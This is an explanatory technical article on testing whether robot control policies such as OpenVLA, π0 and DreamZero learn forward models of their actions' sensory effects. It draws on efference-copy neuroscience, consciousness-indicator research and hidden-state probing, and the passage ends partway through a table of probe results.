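# Testing whether robot policies predict the sensory effects of their own actions

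## What it means for a robot policy to predict the effects of its actions

A robot policy is a trained system that maps a robot's observations, and sometimes an instruction, to actions, which are motor commands. The observations include camera images, joint angles, and sometimes touch or force. A policy can perform well with or without estimating how its commands will change the next camera image. Both kinds of policy often behave alike, so telling them apart takes experiments, which draw on robotics, the neuroscience of movement, and interpretability research (the study of what neural networks compute internally).

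For example, a robot arm might be instructed to push a cup to the right, starting with its gripper a few centimetres to the left of the cup. Its policy might be a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a pretrained vision-language model and then trained to output actions. Its inputs are the latest camera image, the joint readings and the instruction. The network splits these into small pieces called tokens and turns them, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called activations. The activations at a given layer, token position and time make up a hidden state. The policy then outputs an action or, in many current policies, an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions output all at once, such as the next half-second of arm movement.

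A robot arm pushes a cup, and the cup slides to the right in the camera image. Before the arm moved, did the policy's network represent that slide as something that depended on the push?

### The forward model and its neighbours

A forward model is a mapping from the current state and a candidate action to the predicted next state or sensation. In probabilities it is

p(next observation | history, action),

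where the history holds the observations and actions up to the present. For an action chunk, the whole sequence takes the place of the single action, and the predicted observation is the one that follows the last step. A forward model has to give sensible answers for actions that the policy would never choose. With a gentle push to the right as the candidate action, the predicted image has the cup further right. With lifting the arm, the cup stays where it was. With a violent shove, it may lie on its side.

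Three other mappings are easy to confuse with this one.

| Mapping | Input | Output | In the cup case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | History and a candidate action | Next observation | "Push right" yields an image with the cup further right; "lift" yields an image with the cup unmoved |
| Inverse model | History and a desired next observation | Action | An image with the cup further right yields "push right" |
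| Action-free forecast | History | Next observation | The cup will be further right, because in such scenes it usually ends up there |
| Direct mapping | History, perhaps an instruction | Action | "Push right" |

The action-free forecast causes most of the trouble, since it can be just as accurate as a forward model. The two stand in a simple relation. Write π(action | history) for the probability that the policy chooses a given action. Then

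p(next observation | history) = Σ π(action | history) × p(next observation | history, action),

with the sum running over all the actions. The forecast is an average of the forward model's answers, weighted by the policy's habits. If the policy nearly always pushes in this situation, the average is nearly identical to the answer for a push, and no amount of checking predictions against what then happened will separate the two. They come apart only when some other action goes in. The forward model's answer then changes, whereas the forecast has no input through which the action could make a difference.

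A policy can map images directly to commands without predicting anything. If it is trained to copy human demonstrations, it learns which command followed which image, and the training objective doesn't reward it for predicting the next image correctly. It may still learn a forward model, which predicts the effects of its commands, if that helps it copy the demonstrations.

### Observing an action and setting it

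The expression p(next observation | history, action) can also be read in two ways. Conditioning on an action can mean looking only at the recordings in which that action occurred, or it can mean making the action occur regardless of what would otherwise have happened. Statisticians write the second as do(a), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the two can give quite different probabilities.

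Suppose a human operator records demonstrations at a table where half the cups are empty and half are full. Empty cups slide when pushed, and full ones tip over. The cups are opaque, so the robot's camera can't distinguish them, but the operator filled them and knows which are full. The operator therefore pushes nine in ten of the empty cups and only one in ten of the full ones. As a result, 90% of the recorded pushes involve an empty cup, and p(slides | push) is 0.9. If the robot instead pushes every cup, half of them tip over, so p(slides | do(push)) is 0.5. A network that has learned the figure of 0.9 correctly describes the operator's pushes but overestimates how often a cup will slide when the robot pushes all of them.

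On-policy data, meaning recordings in which the robot executed the actions the policy chose, raise a different difficulty. The policy chooses from its inputs, perhaps with some random sampling, and has no other information about the cups. Once the history includes all those inputs, observing an action and setting it give the same distribution over the next observation, for any action the policy sometimes takes. But a policy without randomness takes exactly one action for each history, so the action adds no information and p(next observation | history, action) equals p(next observation | history) on every recording. Its recordings cannot show on their own that a prediction depends on the action, so someone has to substitute a different action to test this.

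### From efference copies to learned forward models

The idea that a moving animal must take account of its own motor commands is much older than robotics. When the eyes turn, the image moves across the retina, but the world appears still. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that an "effort of will" behind the eye movement contributes to what we see.

The modern terms *reafference* and *exafference* date from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's 1950 paper, *Das Reafferenzprinzip*. Physiologists studying reflexes had long asked how an incoming sensory signal produces an outgoing motor signal. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt started instead from the motor signal and asked what the nervous system does with the sensory signal that the movement causes (translated in Hoffmann, 2018). They called this signal reafference. It is self-caused change, while exafference is external change, which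 the animal's own action did not produce.

A fly shows why the distinction is needed. When its surroundings drift to the right, the fly reflexively turns right too, which steadies the image. When the fly voluntarily turns left, the image also drifts to the right. With only this reflex, the fly would swing straight back and could never complete a turn. The proposed solution is an efference copy, a copy of the motor command that the nervous system can compare with the incoming signal, so that the expected part of the drift triggers no response.

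Roger Sperry independently reached much the same principle and coined the term "corollary discharge" for it. *Neural basis of the spontaneous optokinetic response produced by visual inversion* (Sperry, 1950) reports that a southern swellfish swam in forced circles after Sperry surgically rotated one of its eyes by 180 degrees and blinded the other. An internal correction for self-motion would explain this. In a normal fish, the correction cancels the image drift that a turn produces. With the eye upside down, the drift reverses, so the correction adds to it and each turn stimulates more turning.

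An efference copy represents an action in motor terms, such as muscle commands or joint torques. Comparing it with sensory input, such as movement across an image, requires a forward model that translates the command into its expected sensory effects. An engineer can supply an efference copy to a robot with a line of code that feeds the policy's last command back into its input, but this doesn't show whether the network has learned how the command changes the camera image.

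Neural network researchers began studying learned translations of this kind around 1990. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, a 1989 conference paper, defined a forward model as a network that learns the transformation from "proximal" coordinates, such as joint angles or torques, to the "distal" coordinates that describe the result. The forward model was meant to help train controllers, because a teacher usually knows the desired result but not the command that will achieve it. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, described the link between command and result as an unknown dynamical system.

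Training an inverse model directly on random movements and their outcomes fails when several commands lead to the same outcome, because the network averages those commands. For example, if an arm can reach around an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two movements hits the obstacle. Jordan and Rumelhart addressed this by attaching a learned forward model to the controller. Training compares the outcome with the desired one and passes the error back through the forward model, which converts it into a correction to the command.

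The 1989 paper also pointed out that one can often learn the forward model separately from the controller, because the model depends only on the dynamics of the controlled system. How a cup responds to a push doesn't depend on how well the policy chooses pushes. So if a forward model becomes inaccurate as soon as the policy starts choosing actions differently, it was probably modeling, at least in part, how the policy used to choose them.

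Research on human movement also uses forward models to explain how the brain estimates the body's current position when sensory feedback arrives late. In the 1990s, neuroscientists such as Chris Miall and Daniel Wolpert proposed that the brain predicts the limb's position at each moment from the commands already sent, and corrects the movement when the prediction disagrees with the feedback. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report that applies scientific theories of consciousness to AI systems, describes an artificial counterpart that Friedrich and colleagues built in 2021. It combined a forward model's output with delayed sensory input using a Kalman filter, a standard method that weights a prediction and a noisy measurement by their reliability. The resulting estimates guided continuing movement, though only of fairly simple limbs in virtual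 environments.

### Four claims that a test might support

"The policy predicts the effects of its actions" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- The future is readable from the hidden states. A researcher trains a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states, to output the cup's position one second later, and the probe succeeds on recordings that played no part in its training. An action-free forecast would be enough for this. So would something weaker still: the hidden state might encode only the cup's present position and the instruction, with the probe itself learning that cups under this instruction tend to move right.
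- The prediction changes correctly with the action. When the researcher replaces the push with a lift, the predicted cup stays where it is. The word "correctly" matters here, because almost any network that takes an action as input will show some change in its activations when that input changes. The change has to match what would happen under do(lift).
- The policy uses the prediction. If the researcher alters the part of the hidden state that carries the cup's predicted position, and as little else as possible, the later commands change in the way that the altered prediction would call for. A prediction can also lie idle, for instance as a leftover from pretraining.
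- The policy uses the prediction to separate its own effects from outside changes. Suppose that somebody nudges the cup to the right just as the gripper arrives. The camera shows a larger shift than the push alone would produce. A policy with this ability responds differently to the part of the shift that its command accounts for and to the remainder.

A policy can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. It can use a prediction that has nothing to do with its own actions. For example, an arm that picks cups off a conveyor belt needs to predict the motion of the belt, which the arm does not affect. A policy might also run a forward model over several candidate pushes and choose the best, but never compare the predicted image with the one that arrives. It would then be using the forward model to plan, but not to distinguish the changes it caused from external ones. If a probe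 finds no prediction at one layer, the policy may still encode one at another layer or in a form the probe cannot detect.

Separating one's own effects from outside changes is the most demanding of the four abilities. It requires a prediction that varies correctly with the action and a process that compares the prediction with the incoming observation. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt were asking about this ability.

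### Why consciousness researchers ask

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1998 that having a perspective on the world involves keeping track of how one's perceptions depend on one's actions. An animal's sensory input changes when its surroundings change, when it moves, and when something else moves it. To tell these causes apart, the animal has to register its own movements and learn how they affect its input, and in doing so it distinguishes itself, at least implicitly, from its environment. Consciousness arguably requires a single point of view of this sort. According to the sensorimotor theory of perception, conscious experience consists of using practical knowledge of how movement changes sensation.

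Butlin and colleagues turned this idea into a property that can be tested for in a machine. Their proposed embodiment indicator, AE-2, is one of fourteen "indicator properties" that they drew from a range of theories and proposals. A system has AE-2 if it models "output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects" and uses that model "in perception or control". They do not endorse the view that any of the fourteen is necessary for consciousness, or that some set of them is sufficient. They claim that systems with more of the properties are better candidates for consciousness, and in 2023 they found no strong candidate among existing systems.

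In terms of the four claims, AE-2 requires a prediction that depends on the action and that the system uses. Decoding the future from hidden states with a probe would not establish this, however accurate the probe. A system could meet the use requirement by using the prediction to separate self-caused from external change, or to adjust a limb in mid-movement. Planning does not count, because AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, used a model of its moves' consequences to search through possible continuations, and nobody would call it embodied.

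The indicator does not mention a physical body. Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, the thesis that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If that thesis is right, conditions outside the system cannot matter in themselves. A network could in principle receive inputs that fit its outputs only by chance, and it would still run the same computations as a network whose outputs affected its inputs. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its learned model and how it uses that model. A network that steers an avatar in a simulator can qualify, which is convenient for testing.

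Butlin and colleagues also applied the indicator to a robot policy. PaLM-E, a vision-language model from Google, wrote high-level plans, and a separate policy, trained to imitate human control of a robot, carried them out. If the instruction was to push a block east and the images showed it moving north, the policy might in principle detect the mismatch and correct its course, because its input included some past observations. But they objected that such a policy learns which images tend to follow one another in a task, and which commands go with them, without learning how its commands change the images. They left the matter undecided. The objection seems strongest for a policy that receives only images. A policy that also receives its past commands at least has data from which it could learn how they change the images, even from demonstrations.

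In 2019, Merel and colleagues trained a simulated rodent to control a body with 38 degrees of freedom, and it is similarly unclear whether the rodent relied on a learned model of that body. Its recurrent network could have learned one, but nothing in its surroundings changed except through its own movements, and a repertoire of stock movements such as running and jumping may have been enough for its four tasks. Butlin and colleagues concluded that architecture, training and behaviour do not always settle whether a system relies on such a model, and when they don't, one has to look inside the network.

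*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, lists mastery of sensorimotor contingencies among its indicators. The evidence it calls for includes signs that a system anticipates how its actions will change its sensory input and is surprised when the usual connection between them fails.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this bears on consciousness. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living, organic substrate, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains. If they are right, a robot policy could have a flawless forward model, use it constantly, and be no closer to having experiences. In their 2023 report, Butlin and colleagues grant that functionalism is disputed but adopt it for pragmatic reasons. It makes the inner workings of AI systems relevant to the question, so researchers can at least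 work out what would follow if it were true. The final estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious then depends on one's confidence in functionalism, the strength of the evidence for each theory, and how similar the system's functions are to those the theory describes. The group's later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps this approach and presents the indicators as a way to inform how confident one should be that a particular system is conscious.

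This is a fair answer to the charge of assuming what needs proof. It does less against *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), which imagines a machine with every property on the 2023 list and argues that we should still suspend judgement about it. It also leaves open how far an indicator should move anyone's estimate, a gap that Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, sets out in terms of odds:

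odds of consciousness after finding the indicator = odds before × p(indicator | conscious) / p(indicator | not conscious).

Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability to a given robot policy being conscious, then learns that it uses a forward model in control. If the ratio on the right is 2, the probability rises to about 2%; if it is 20, to about 17%. Measuring the ratio would require artificial systems already known to be conscious or not conscious, and there are none. Evidence from humans and other animals could at best establish the ratio for living things, and applying it to machines requires what Koch calls a bridge assumption. Koch accepts that functionalism can supply one, provided that the machine preserves the functional organisation that matters for consciousness. But if an indicator is described too coarsely, a machine might meet it without preserving that organisation.

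## Where a prediction could sit in a robot policy

A forward model takes a candidate action as input, so a prediction about a particular push can exist only in the parts of a network that information about the push has reached. In many policies, this rules out most of the hidden states before any experiment. Tracing a single control step, meaning everything a policy computes between receiving an observation and issuing its next action or action chunk, helps show which ones remain. Most current policies output an action as a sequence of tokens, refine a whole chunk from random noise, or generate future images along with the actions.

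### Action tokens in sequence

OpenVLA is a VLA with seven billion weights, which its developers have published along with the training code. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model that receives an instruction and one camera image, with no joint readings or earlier images. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features, and a small network converts these into tokens for Llama 2, a language model. Llama 2 processes them together with the instruction and outputs seven numbers. Six describe how far the gripper should move and turn, and the seventh opens or closes it. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token so that the language model could output it.

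The policy generates the tokens one at a time. The network takes the image and the instruction and computes a probability for each of the 256 bins of the first number. The software running the model picks a bin and feeds its token back in, and the network computes probabilities for the second number. These steps repeat until the software has picked all seven tokens, and then it sends the action to the robot.

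In Llama 2, the activations at one token position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. The hidden states for the image and the instruction are therefore complete before the software picks the first action token, and its choice does not change them. They can encode the distribution of likely actions, and could even encode predictions for several candidate pushes if the network compares candidates by predicting their effects. But they cannot encode a prediction that depends on which candidate the software picks.

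If the software always picks the most probable token, the early hidden states determine the action, and the network could in principle predict the action's outcome in advance. Swapping in a different action token would not change such a prediction.

OpenVLA generates an action as seven tokens, feeding each one back into the network to produce the next. The control step ends with the seventh token, which is never fed back, so in an ordinary run no hidden state reflects the complete action. To get one, a researcher has to append the last token and run the network once more. Any prediction found there came too late to influence the action, and OpenVLA carries nothing over to the next control step. If OpenVLA uses a forward model at all, it must apply it to candidate actions before choosing one, or to the part of the action already chosen while it computes the rest.

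The training objective scored only the predicted action tokens. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the bins with a small output network that computes continuous numbers, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The last hidden states then determine the action exactly. But because the action is only an output, a researcher has no ready-made place to insert a different one.

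### Refining a whole chunk

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that outputs 50 future actions at once. The policy receives the current images from two or three cameras, an instruction and the current joint angles. A vision-language model with three billion weights processes the images and the instruction, and a separate set of 300 million weights, the "action expert", processes the joint angles and the actions.

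The method is called flow matching. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated chunk with random noise,

noisy chunk(τ) = τ × demonstrated chunk + (1 − τ) × noise,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). The network learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is running, the policy starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps,

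chunk(τ + 0.1) = chunk(τ) + 0.1 × network output.

The network therefore receives the action gradually. On the first pass, its action input is noise and does not yet resemble a push. On the tenth pass, τ is 0.9 and the input is close to the final chunk. The finished chunk goes to the robot without passing through the network again. The starting noise and the observation already determine that chunk, since the ten steps add no further randomness, but the network would have to carry out the remaining steps internally to predict it.

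Black and colleagues also divided the network's input into three blocks. The images and the instruction form the first, the joint angles the second, and the noisy chunk the third. Each block can draw only on itself and on earlier blocks. The hidden states of the large vision-language model therefore contain nothing about the chosen action, and they reflect the joint angles only as far as the arm is visible in the images. The software computes these hidden states once and reuses them in all ten passes. A prediction about the chunk being generated has to sit in the action expert, which holds about a tenth of the weights.

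Unlike a prediction about OpenVLA's complete action, this one could arrive in time to change the action. If the action expert predicted halfway through that the push would topple the cup, it could use the remaining passes to produce a gentler one. It is unclear whether training encourages this. Under the schedule that Black and colleagues give, only about 3% of training examples have τ above 0.9, where little noise remains. They also cite an argument from image generation that a network given such input need only learn to copy it. Training may therefore do least to encourage predicting an action's consequences in the passes where the action is clearest.

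*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this basic arrangement in a model of about five billion weights and cuts the ten steps to five. It also stops the action expert's errors from training the vision-language model, which instead learns by predicting actions as discrete tokens. A prediction that helped only the action expert would therefore not change the vision-language model.

π0.7 can also receive "subgoal images", pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image generator produces them from the current images, a short instruction and labels such as the desired speed. Ai and colleagues call this generator a world model, but it has no action input, so in the terms used here it makes an action-free forecast. π0.7 then finds actions that lead to the pictured scene, a task they liken to inverse dynamics. A researcher who finds the future encoded in π0.7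 should first check that it wasn't simply copied from a subgoal image. That is easy to do, because only a quarter of the training examples included such images and the policy works without them.

### Generating images and actions together

Policies that generate future images as well as actions are called world action models. The images may be only a forecast that isn't conditioned on the robot's actions, which is why the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for systems that predict how the future changes with those actions.

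One can write the joint probability of images and actions in two equally correct ways:

p(images, actions | history) = p(images | history) × p(actions | history, images)

p(images, actions | history) = p(actions | history) × p(images | history, actions)

The upper line is an action-free forecast followed by an inverse model, and the lower line is a direct mapping followed by a forward model. Both could be derived from a perfectly learned joint probability. But a real network computes things in some order, and it has learned only about the combinations of images and actions in its training data.

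WorldVLA outputs image tokens and action tokens in a single sequence, so the hidden states at the image positions can depend on the action only if the action tokens come first. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the quality of WorldVLA's actions depends on this ordering and on which tokens can attend to which. Dependence on earlier actions also lets an early error in an action spread through the rest of the sequence, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out.

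DreamZero, an NVIDIA model with 14 billion weights, generates video and actions together instead of producing one before the other. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it on a video generator and trained it to start from noise and jointly refine the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching actions. They describe it as a video forecast combined with an inverse model, though one network does both jobs.

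The reported failures fit that description. When the instruction was to pick up a marker and draw a line, the generated video showed the left arm passing the marker to the right arm, and the robot then did exactly that. Most failures likewise began in the video. A close match between video and movement is expected if the network fits its actions to a forecast, but it doesn't show that the video would have changed if the actions had been different.

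To test this, a researcher could hold the actions fixed at chosen values while the network refines only the video. This can work only if the video tokens can use information from the action tokens, which the researcher could check in the code. The test would also give DreamZero unfamiliar inputs, because its main training always applied the same amount of noise to video and actions, and so never paired noise-free actions with noisy video. Ye and colleagues did train a faster variant, DreamZero-Flash, on such pairs, using very noisy video and actions at every noise level. But in their example configuration, fewer than 1% of training examples have video that is more than half refined, so only the early part of the test would resemble the variant's training.

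*Unified Video Action Model* (2025) presents UVA, a network that forms one joint representation and has separate decoders for images and actions. Depending on which inputs the user masks, the network operates as a policy, a forward model or an inverse model. *Motus* (2025) and *SUAVE* (2026) describe networks that can switch roles in a similar way. When UVA runs as a policy, the joint representation is complete before the action decoder samples an action, so the representation cannot contain a prediction specific to that action. When UVA runs as a forward model, the action is an input. Good results in the forward role show that the weights encode a forward model, but the network may not use it when running as a policy.

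### What memory permits

Suppose the robot has just pushed the cup three centimetres to the right. In a second case, the arm moved to the same place without touching the cup, and a person slid the cup the same distance to the right. The camera image, joint angles and instruction are now identical in both cases. OpenVLA and π0 use only these inputs at each control step, so they compute the same hidden states and the same distribution of actions. Such a policy may react to a cup lying on its side, but it is reacting to the image, not to a mismatch between the image and an earlier prediction.

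A policy can make that comparison by storing the prediction until the next control step, or by taking the earlier image and action as input and computing the prediction again. Earlier images alone are enough to check a forecast that doesn't depend on the robot's actions, such as that a rolling cup will keep rolling. Past joint readings help further, but they record how the arm moved, not what the policy commanded. When an obstacle stops the arm, its motion differs from the command, and that difference is one of the external changes a policy would need to notice.

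Most VLAs before 2026 received a single observation, according to *MEM* (2026). In that paper, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues added a memory to π0.6, a predecessor of π0.7. In training, their policy received six observations one second apart, and they later extended this to 18 frames covering 54 seconds. Memory is still far from universal. *Rho* (2026) introduced a flow-matching policy of the same name in September 2026. At each control step, it works from the images, the instruction and the robot's state. So does GR00T N1.5, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

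| Policy | Camera frames | Joint readings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | Current | None |
| π0 (2024) | Current | Current |
| GR00T N1.5 (2025) | Current | Current |
| Rho (2026) | Current | Current |
| π0.6 with memory (2026) | Six, extendable to 18 | Current and past |
| π0.7 (2026) | Up to six history frames, one second apart | Current and past |
| DreamZero (2026) | Up to 6.6 seconds of video | Current |

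At run time, none of these policies receives a record of the commands that led to the current image. π0.7 comes closest, because it receives the actions left over from its previous chunk. These are committed actions that the robot carries out while the network computes the next chunk, so they come after the current image and did not cause it. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that some joint video-action models do take past actions as input. A policy with a memory may learn to copy its earlier actions, a known risk that Torne and colleagues mention. Its behaviour would then depend on past commands even without a forward model.

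DreamZero generates a detailed video prediction, but after each chunk the software discards it and puts the real frames into the network's memory. This keeps errors from accumulating, but it also means the network never has the predicted and real frames together to compare. The next control step could compute a new forecast from the older frames, but without the past action it could not recover what that action should have caused. It might infer the action from the frames, but an action inferred this way will tend to fit whatever happened, including any part that somebody else caused.

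If a policy has a memory, the memory's design affects where to look for a comparison between old and new images. In Torne and colleagues' design, which π0.7 also uses, the vision encoder merges past frames into the features of the current one, so the language model has no separate positions for them. The comparison could therefore take place inside the encoder. Ai and colleagues also left out the entire history in 30% of cases during training, so a researcher can run the same weights with and without memory. Any response that remains without memory cannot be a response to a mismatch with the past.

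### Which tests suit which policies

In the table, "impossible" means that no outcome could count as a positive result for the policy as it stands. Retraining the policy with a memory would remove the obstacle but produce a different policy.

| Test | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.7 | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the future from hidden states | Possible | Possible | Possible, with subgoal images switched off | Possible, and one can also score the generated video |
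| Substitute an action and check the prediction | Needs modification: feed in seven substitute tokens and run an extra pass | Needs modification: give the action expert a substitute chunk with little noise | Needs the same modification as π0 | Needs modification: hold the actions fixed while the video forms |
| Edit a prediction and watch the commands | Possible until the last token | Possible during the ten steps | Possible during the five steps | Possible, by editing the half-formed video |
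| Infer a prediction from behaviour | Possible, but one frame gives little information about motion | Possible, with the same limit | Possible | Possible |
| Measure surprise at perturbed feedback | Impossible | Impossible | Possible for forecasts from past frames; effects of commands need past actions as input | Possible for forecasts from past frames; effects of commands need past actions as input |
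| Separate self-caused from external change | Impossible | Impossible | Partly possible from past joint readings; a full test needs past actions and retraining | Needs past actions in memory, and probably retraining |

UVA would need no modification for the substitution test when it runs as a forward model, but the result wouldn't apply to UVA as a policy. In OpenVLA and π0, substitution can reveal only predictions that form after the action has begun to enter the network. If the network compares candidate actions before then, substitution won't change their predicted outcomes, and the researcher would have to find and edit those predictions instead.

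Access also limits the choice, because reading or editing hidden states requires a copy of the weights. Anyone can download OpenVLA and DreamZero. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) links to public code for π0 and π0.5, but describes a hosted service for the company's latest models, where customers upload data and receive the model's output. Unless the service also exposes activations, outside researchers can run only behavioural tests on those models.

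### Systems to compare against

A negative result means little unless the same test detects a forward model in a system known to contain one. V-JEPA 2-AC is a good candidate for this positive control. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes training a video encoder, then freezing it and training a second network that uses the robot's actions and joint readings to predict the encoder's features for upcoming frames. If a test finds that these predictions don't depend on the action, the test is probably wrong.

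V-JEPA 2-AC has weaknesses as a control. Its training data came from people operating a robot arm remotely, so it may have learned some of the operators' habits, like the network that learned from an operator who knew which cups were full. Its predictions are therefore worth checking first against simulator branches, which are continuations run from the same saved simulator state with different actions. V-JEPA 2-AC is also not a policy, and it can control a robot only with a planner that searches for actions whose predicted result resembles a goal image. In an editing test, the control has to include the planner so that a changed prediction can lead to a different action. A test that distinguishes self-caused from external change also needs a step that subtracts the predicted features from the received ones.

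The control should ideally use the same robot and similar cameras as the policy. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on DROID, a public collection of recordings from Franka arms, and Ye and colleagues evaluated versions of DreamZero and π0.5 trained on the same collection. OpenVLA is a poorer match because its developers dropped DROID for the last third of training after accuracy on it stayed low. *RoboJEPA* (2026) applies the V-JEPA 2-AC design to a much larger mixture of data from many robots, so it may suit other policies better.

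Another comparison is an untrained copy of the policy, with the same architecture but random weights. Random networks preserve a good deal of information about their inputs, and a substituted action will change their activations too, so a trained policy's score is evidence of learning only if it is clearly better than the random copy's. The vision-language model before any robot training (Prismatic for OpenVLA, PaliGemma for π0) is also a useful comparison, because it separates what the policy learned from robot data from what it had already learned from web data. For π0's action expert, only the random copy makes sense, because the developers trained it from scratch.

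The last comparison uses features from the policy's vision encoder alone, with its weights frozen. If a probe can predict the cup's future position as well from these features as from deeper layers, the deeper layers have added nothing that the test can detect. OpenVLA has two encoders to test, the original and the one in the finished policy, because its developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model. They found this crucial. When they adapted the model to new tasks, keeping the encoder fixed lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 47.0%. Testing both encoders shows whether robot training added information about the future to the visual features. In π0.7, the encoder also combines several frames, so it may be able to extrapolate a moving cup's path without the rest of the network.

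None of these encoders receives the action that the policy is about to take. If the hidden states being tested come from a point after the action has entered the network, the probe on the encoder should also receive that action as input. Otherwise, the probe on the policy's hidden states could predict better merely because those states contain the command and the probe has learned what such commands usually do.

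## Probing hidden states for future observations

Researchers can probe a policy's hidden states for information about future observations without interfering with the policy. They save the activations while the robot works as usual, then train a probe to predict later observations from them. Probes often score well, but the source of the predictive information is hard to identify, because a detailed encoding of the current observation, an encoding of the chosen action and a forward model can each raise the score.

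### The procedure

1. Record episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. At every control step, save the observation, the hidden states and the action that the robot executed. Failed attempts belong in the data too. If every recorded push leaves the cup on its target, a probe can do well just by learning where the target is.
2. Choose what to predict. Future joint positions are easy to log, but they mostly follow from the command. An object's pose (its position and orientation) is more informative about the robot's effect on the world, though outside a simulator it requires a tracking system. Contact gives a simple yes-or-no label. An image embedding, the list of numbers that a vision encoder produces for a later image, needs no labelling but mixes the arm, the objects and the background.
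3. Choose a horizon. Over a very short one, the cup barely moves and measurement noise dominates. Over a long one, the outcome also depends on later actions, which the policy will choose in response to images it hasn't yet received. A horizon that ends within the current action chunk avoids that dependence.
4. Extract the hidden states, layer by layer, at chosen token positions. Averaging over all the image positions keeps the files small but discards much of the information about where things are. In a flow-matching policy such as π0, the choice of refinement pass matters too.
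5. Train the probes while keeping the policy's weights fixed. A linear probe computes W × hidden state + b, and training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. A small nonlinear network can find information stored in a less convenient form, but it can also do more of the predicting itself.
6. Test on new material. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so each episode has to go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Holding out whole objects and tasks is a harder test, and shows whether the probe has found anything general.

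The usual score for a continuous target is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the target).

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

The choice between linear and nonlinear probes can determine the result. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 study of several VLA architectures, linear probes read action-related features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. A linear probe may therefore fail even when a network contains the information, because the network stores it in a nonlinear form.

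Each probe score also needs to be compared with two simple baselines. The first predicts that nothing changes. Suppose the cup's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm across the recordings and typically changes by 2 cm over the next second. Predicting no change then gives an R² of 1 − 2²/10² = 0.96 without any knowledge of the future. Having the probe predict the change in position instead removes this advantage. The second baseline is a probe that receives only the current observation, such as the vision encoder's features.

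### Reading the present from OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenVLA as it performed ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They collected five successful episodes per task. They then trained linear probes to predict whether each of 224 statements about objects was true, such as whether a bowl was on the plate, along with 12 about the robot's activity, such as whether it was holding the bowl or should move towards the plate. Each of the two groups of statements had its own probe at each of 33 layers (counting the language model's input as a layer). On unseen episodes, accuracy exceeded 90% at most layers.

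This result is about the present because Lu and colleagues deliberately paired each hidden state with the labels from the same moment. Even the label "should move towards the plate" describes the current stage of the task.

The accuracy figure is also hard to judge on its own. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, so a statement that was true 95% of the time could stay in. A probe that always answered "true" would then be right 95% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of what reward training teaches networks, corrects for this with

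recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate),

where the majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. For that statement, a probe with 96% accuracy has a recovery of only 20%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their data made the probes' job easy, because everything except the two bowls started in the same place in every task and the bowl always went onto the plate. They suggest this may be why they didn't find what they had expected, namely object states in early layers and action states in later ones.

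A forward model still needs a description of the present to start from, so readable object states are a precondition. It also needs physical properties, since how far a cup slides, for example, depends on its mass and on friction. The evidence that policies encode these properties is less encouraging. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) probed several VLA policies for them and found them only weakly encoded, according to a summary in *PDRVLA* (2026). The policies also failed to adapt their movements reliably when an object's mass changed.

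### Reading the future from OpenVLA

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, probed for the future directly. They averaged the image embedding over all image positions to get one vector e(t) for each time step t. The target was the change in that vector,

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t),

for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. Predicting no change earns nothing here. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps in total, divided equally among LIBERO's four task suites. Linear and small nonlinear probes received the averaged activations from layer 7, 15, 22 or 30, in some cases together with the current embedding. Baseline probes received the current embedding alone.

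The best probes using OpenVLA's activations reached these R² values on test data:

| LIBERO suite | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

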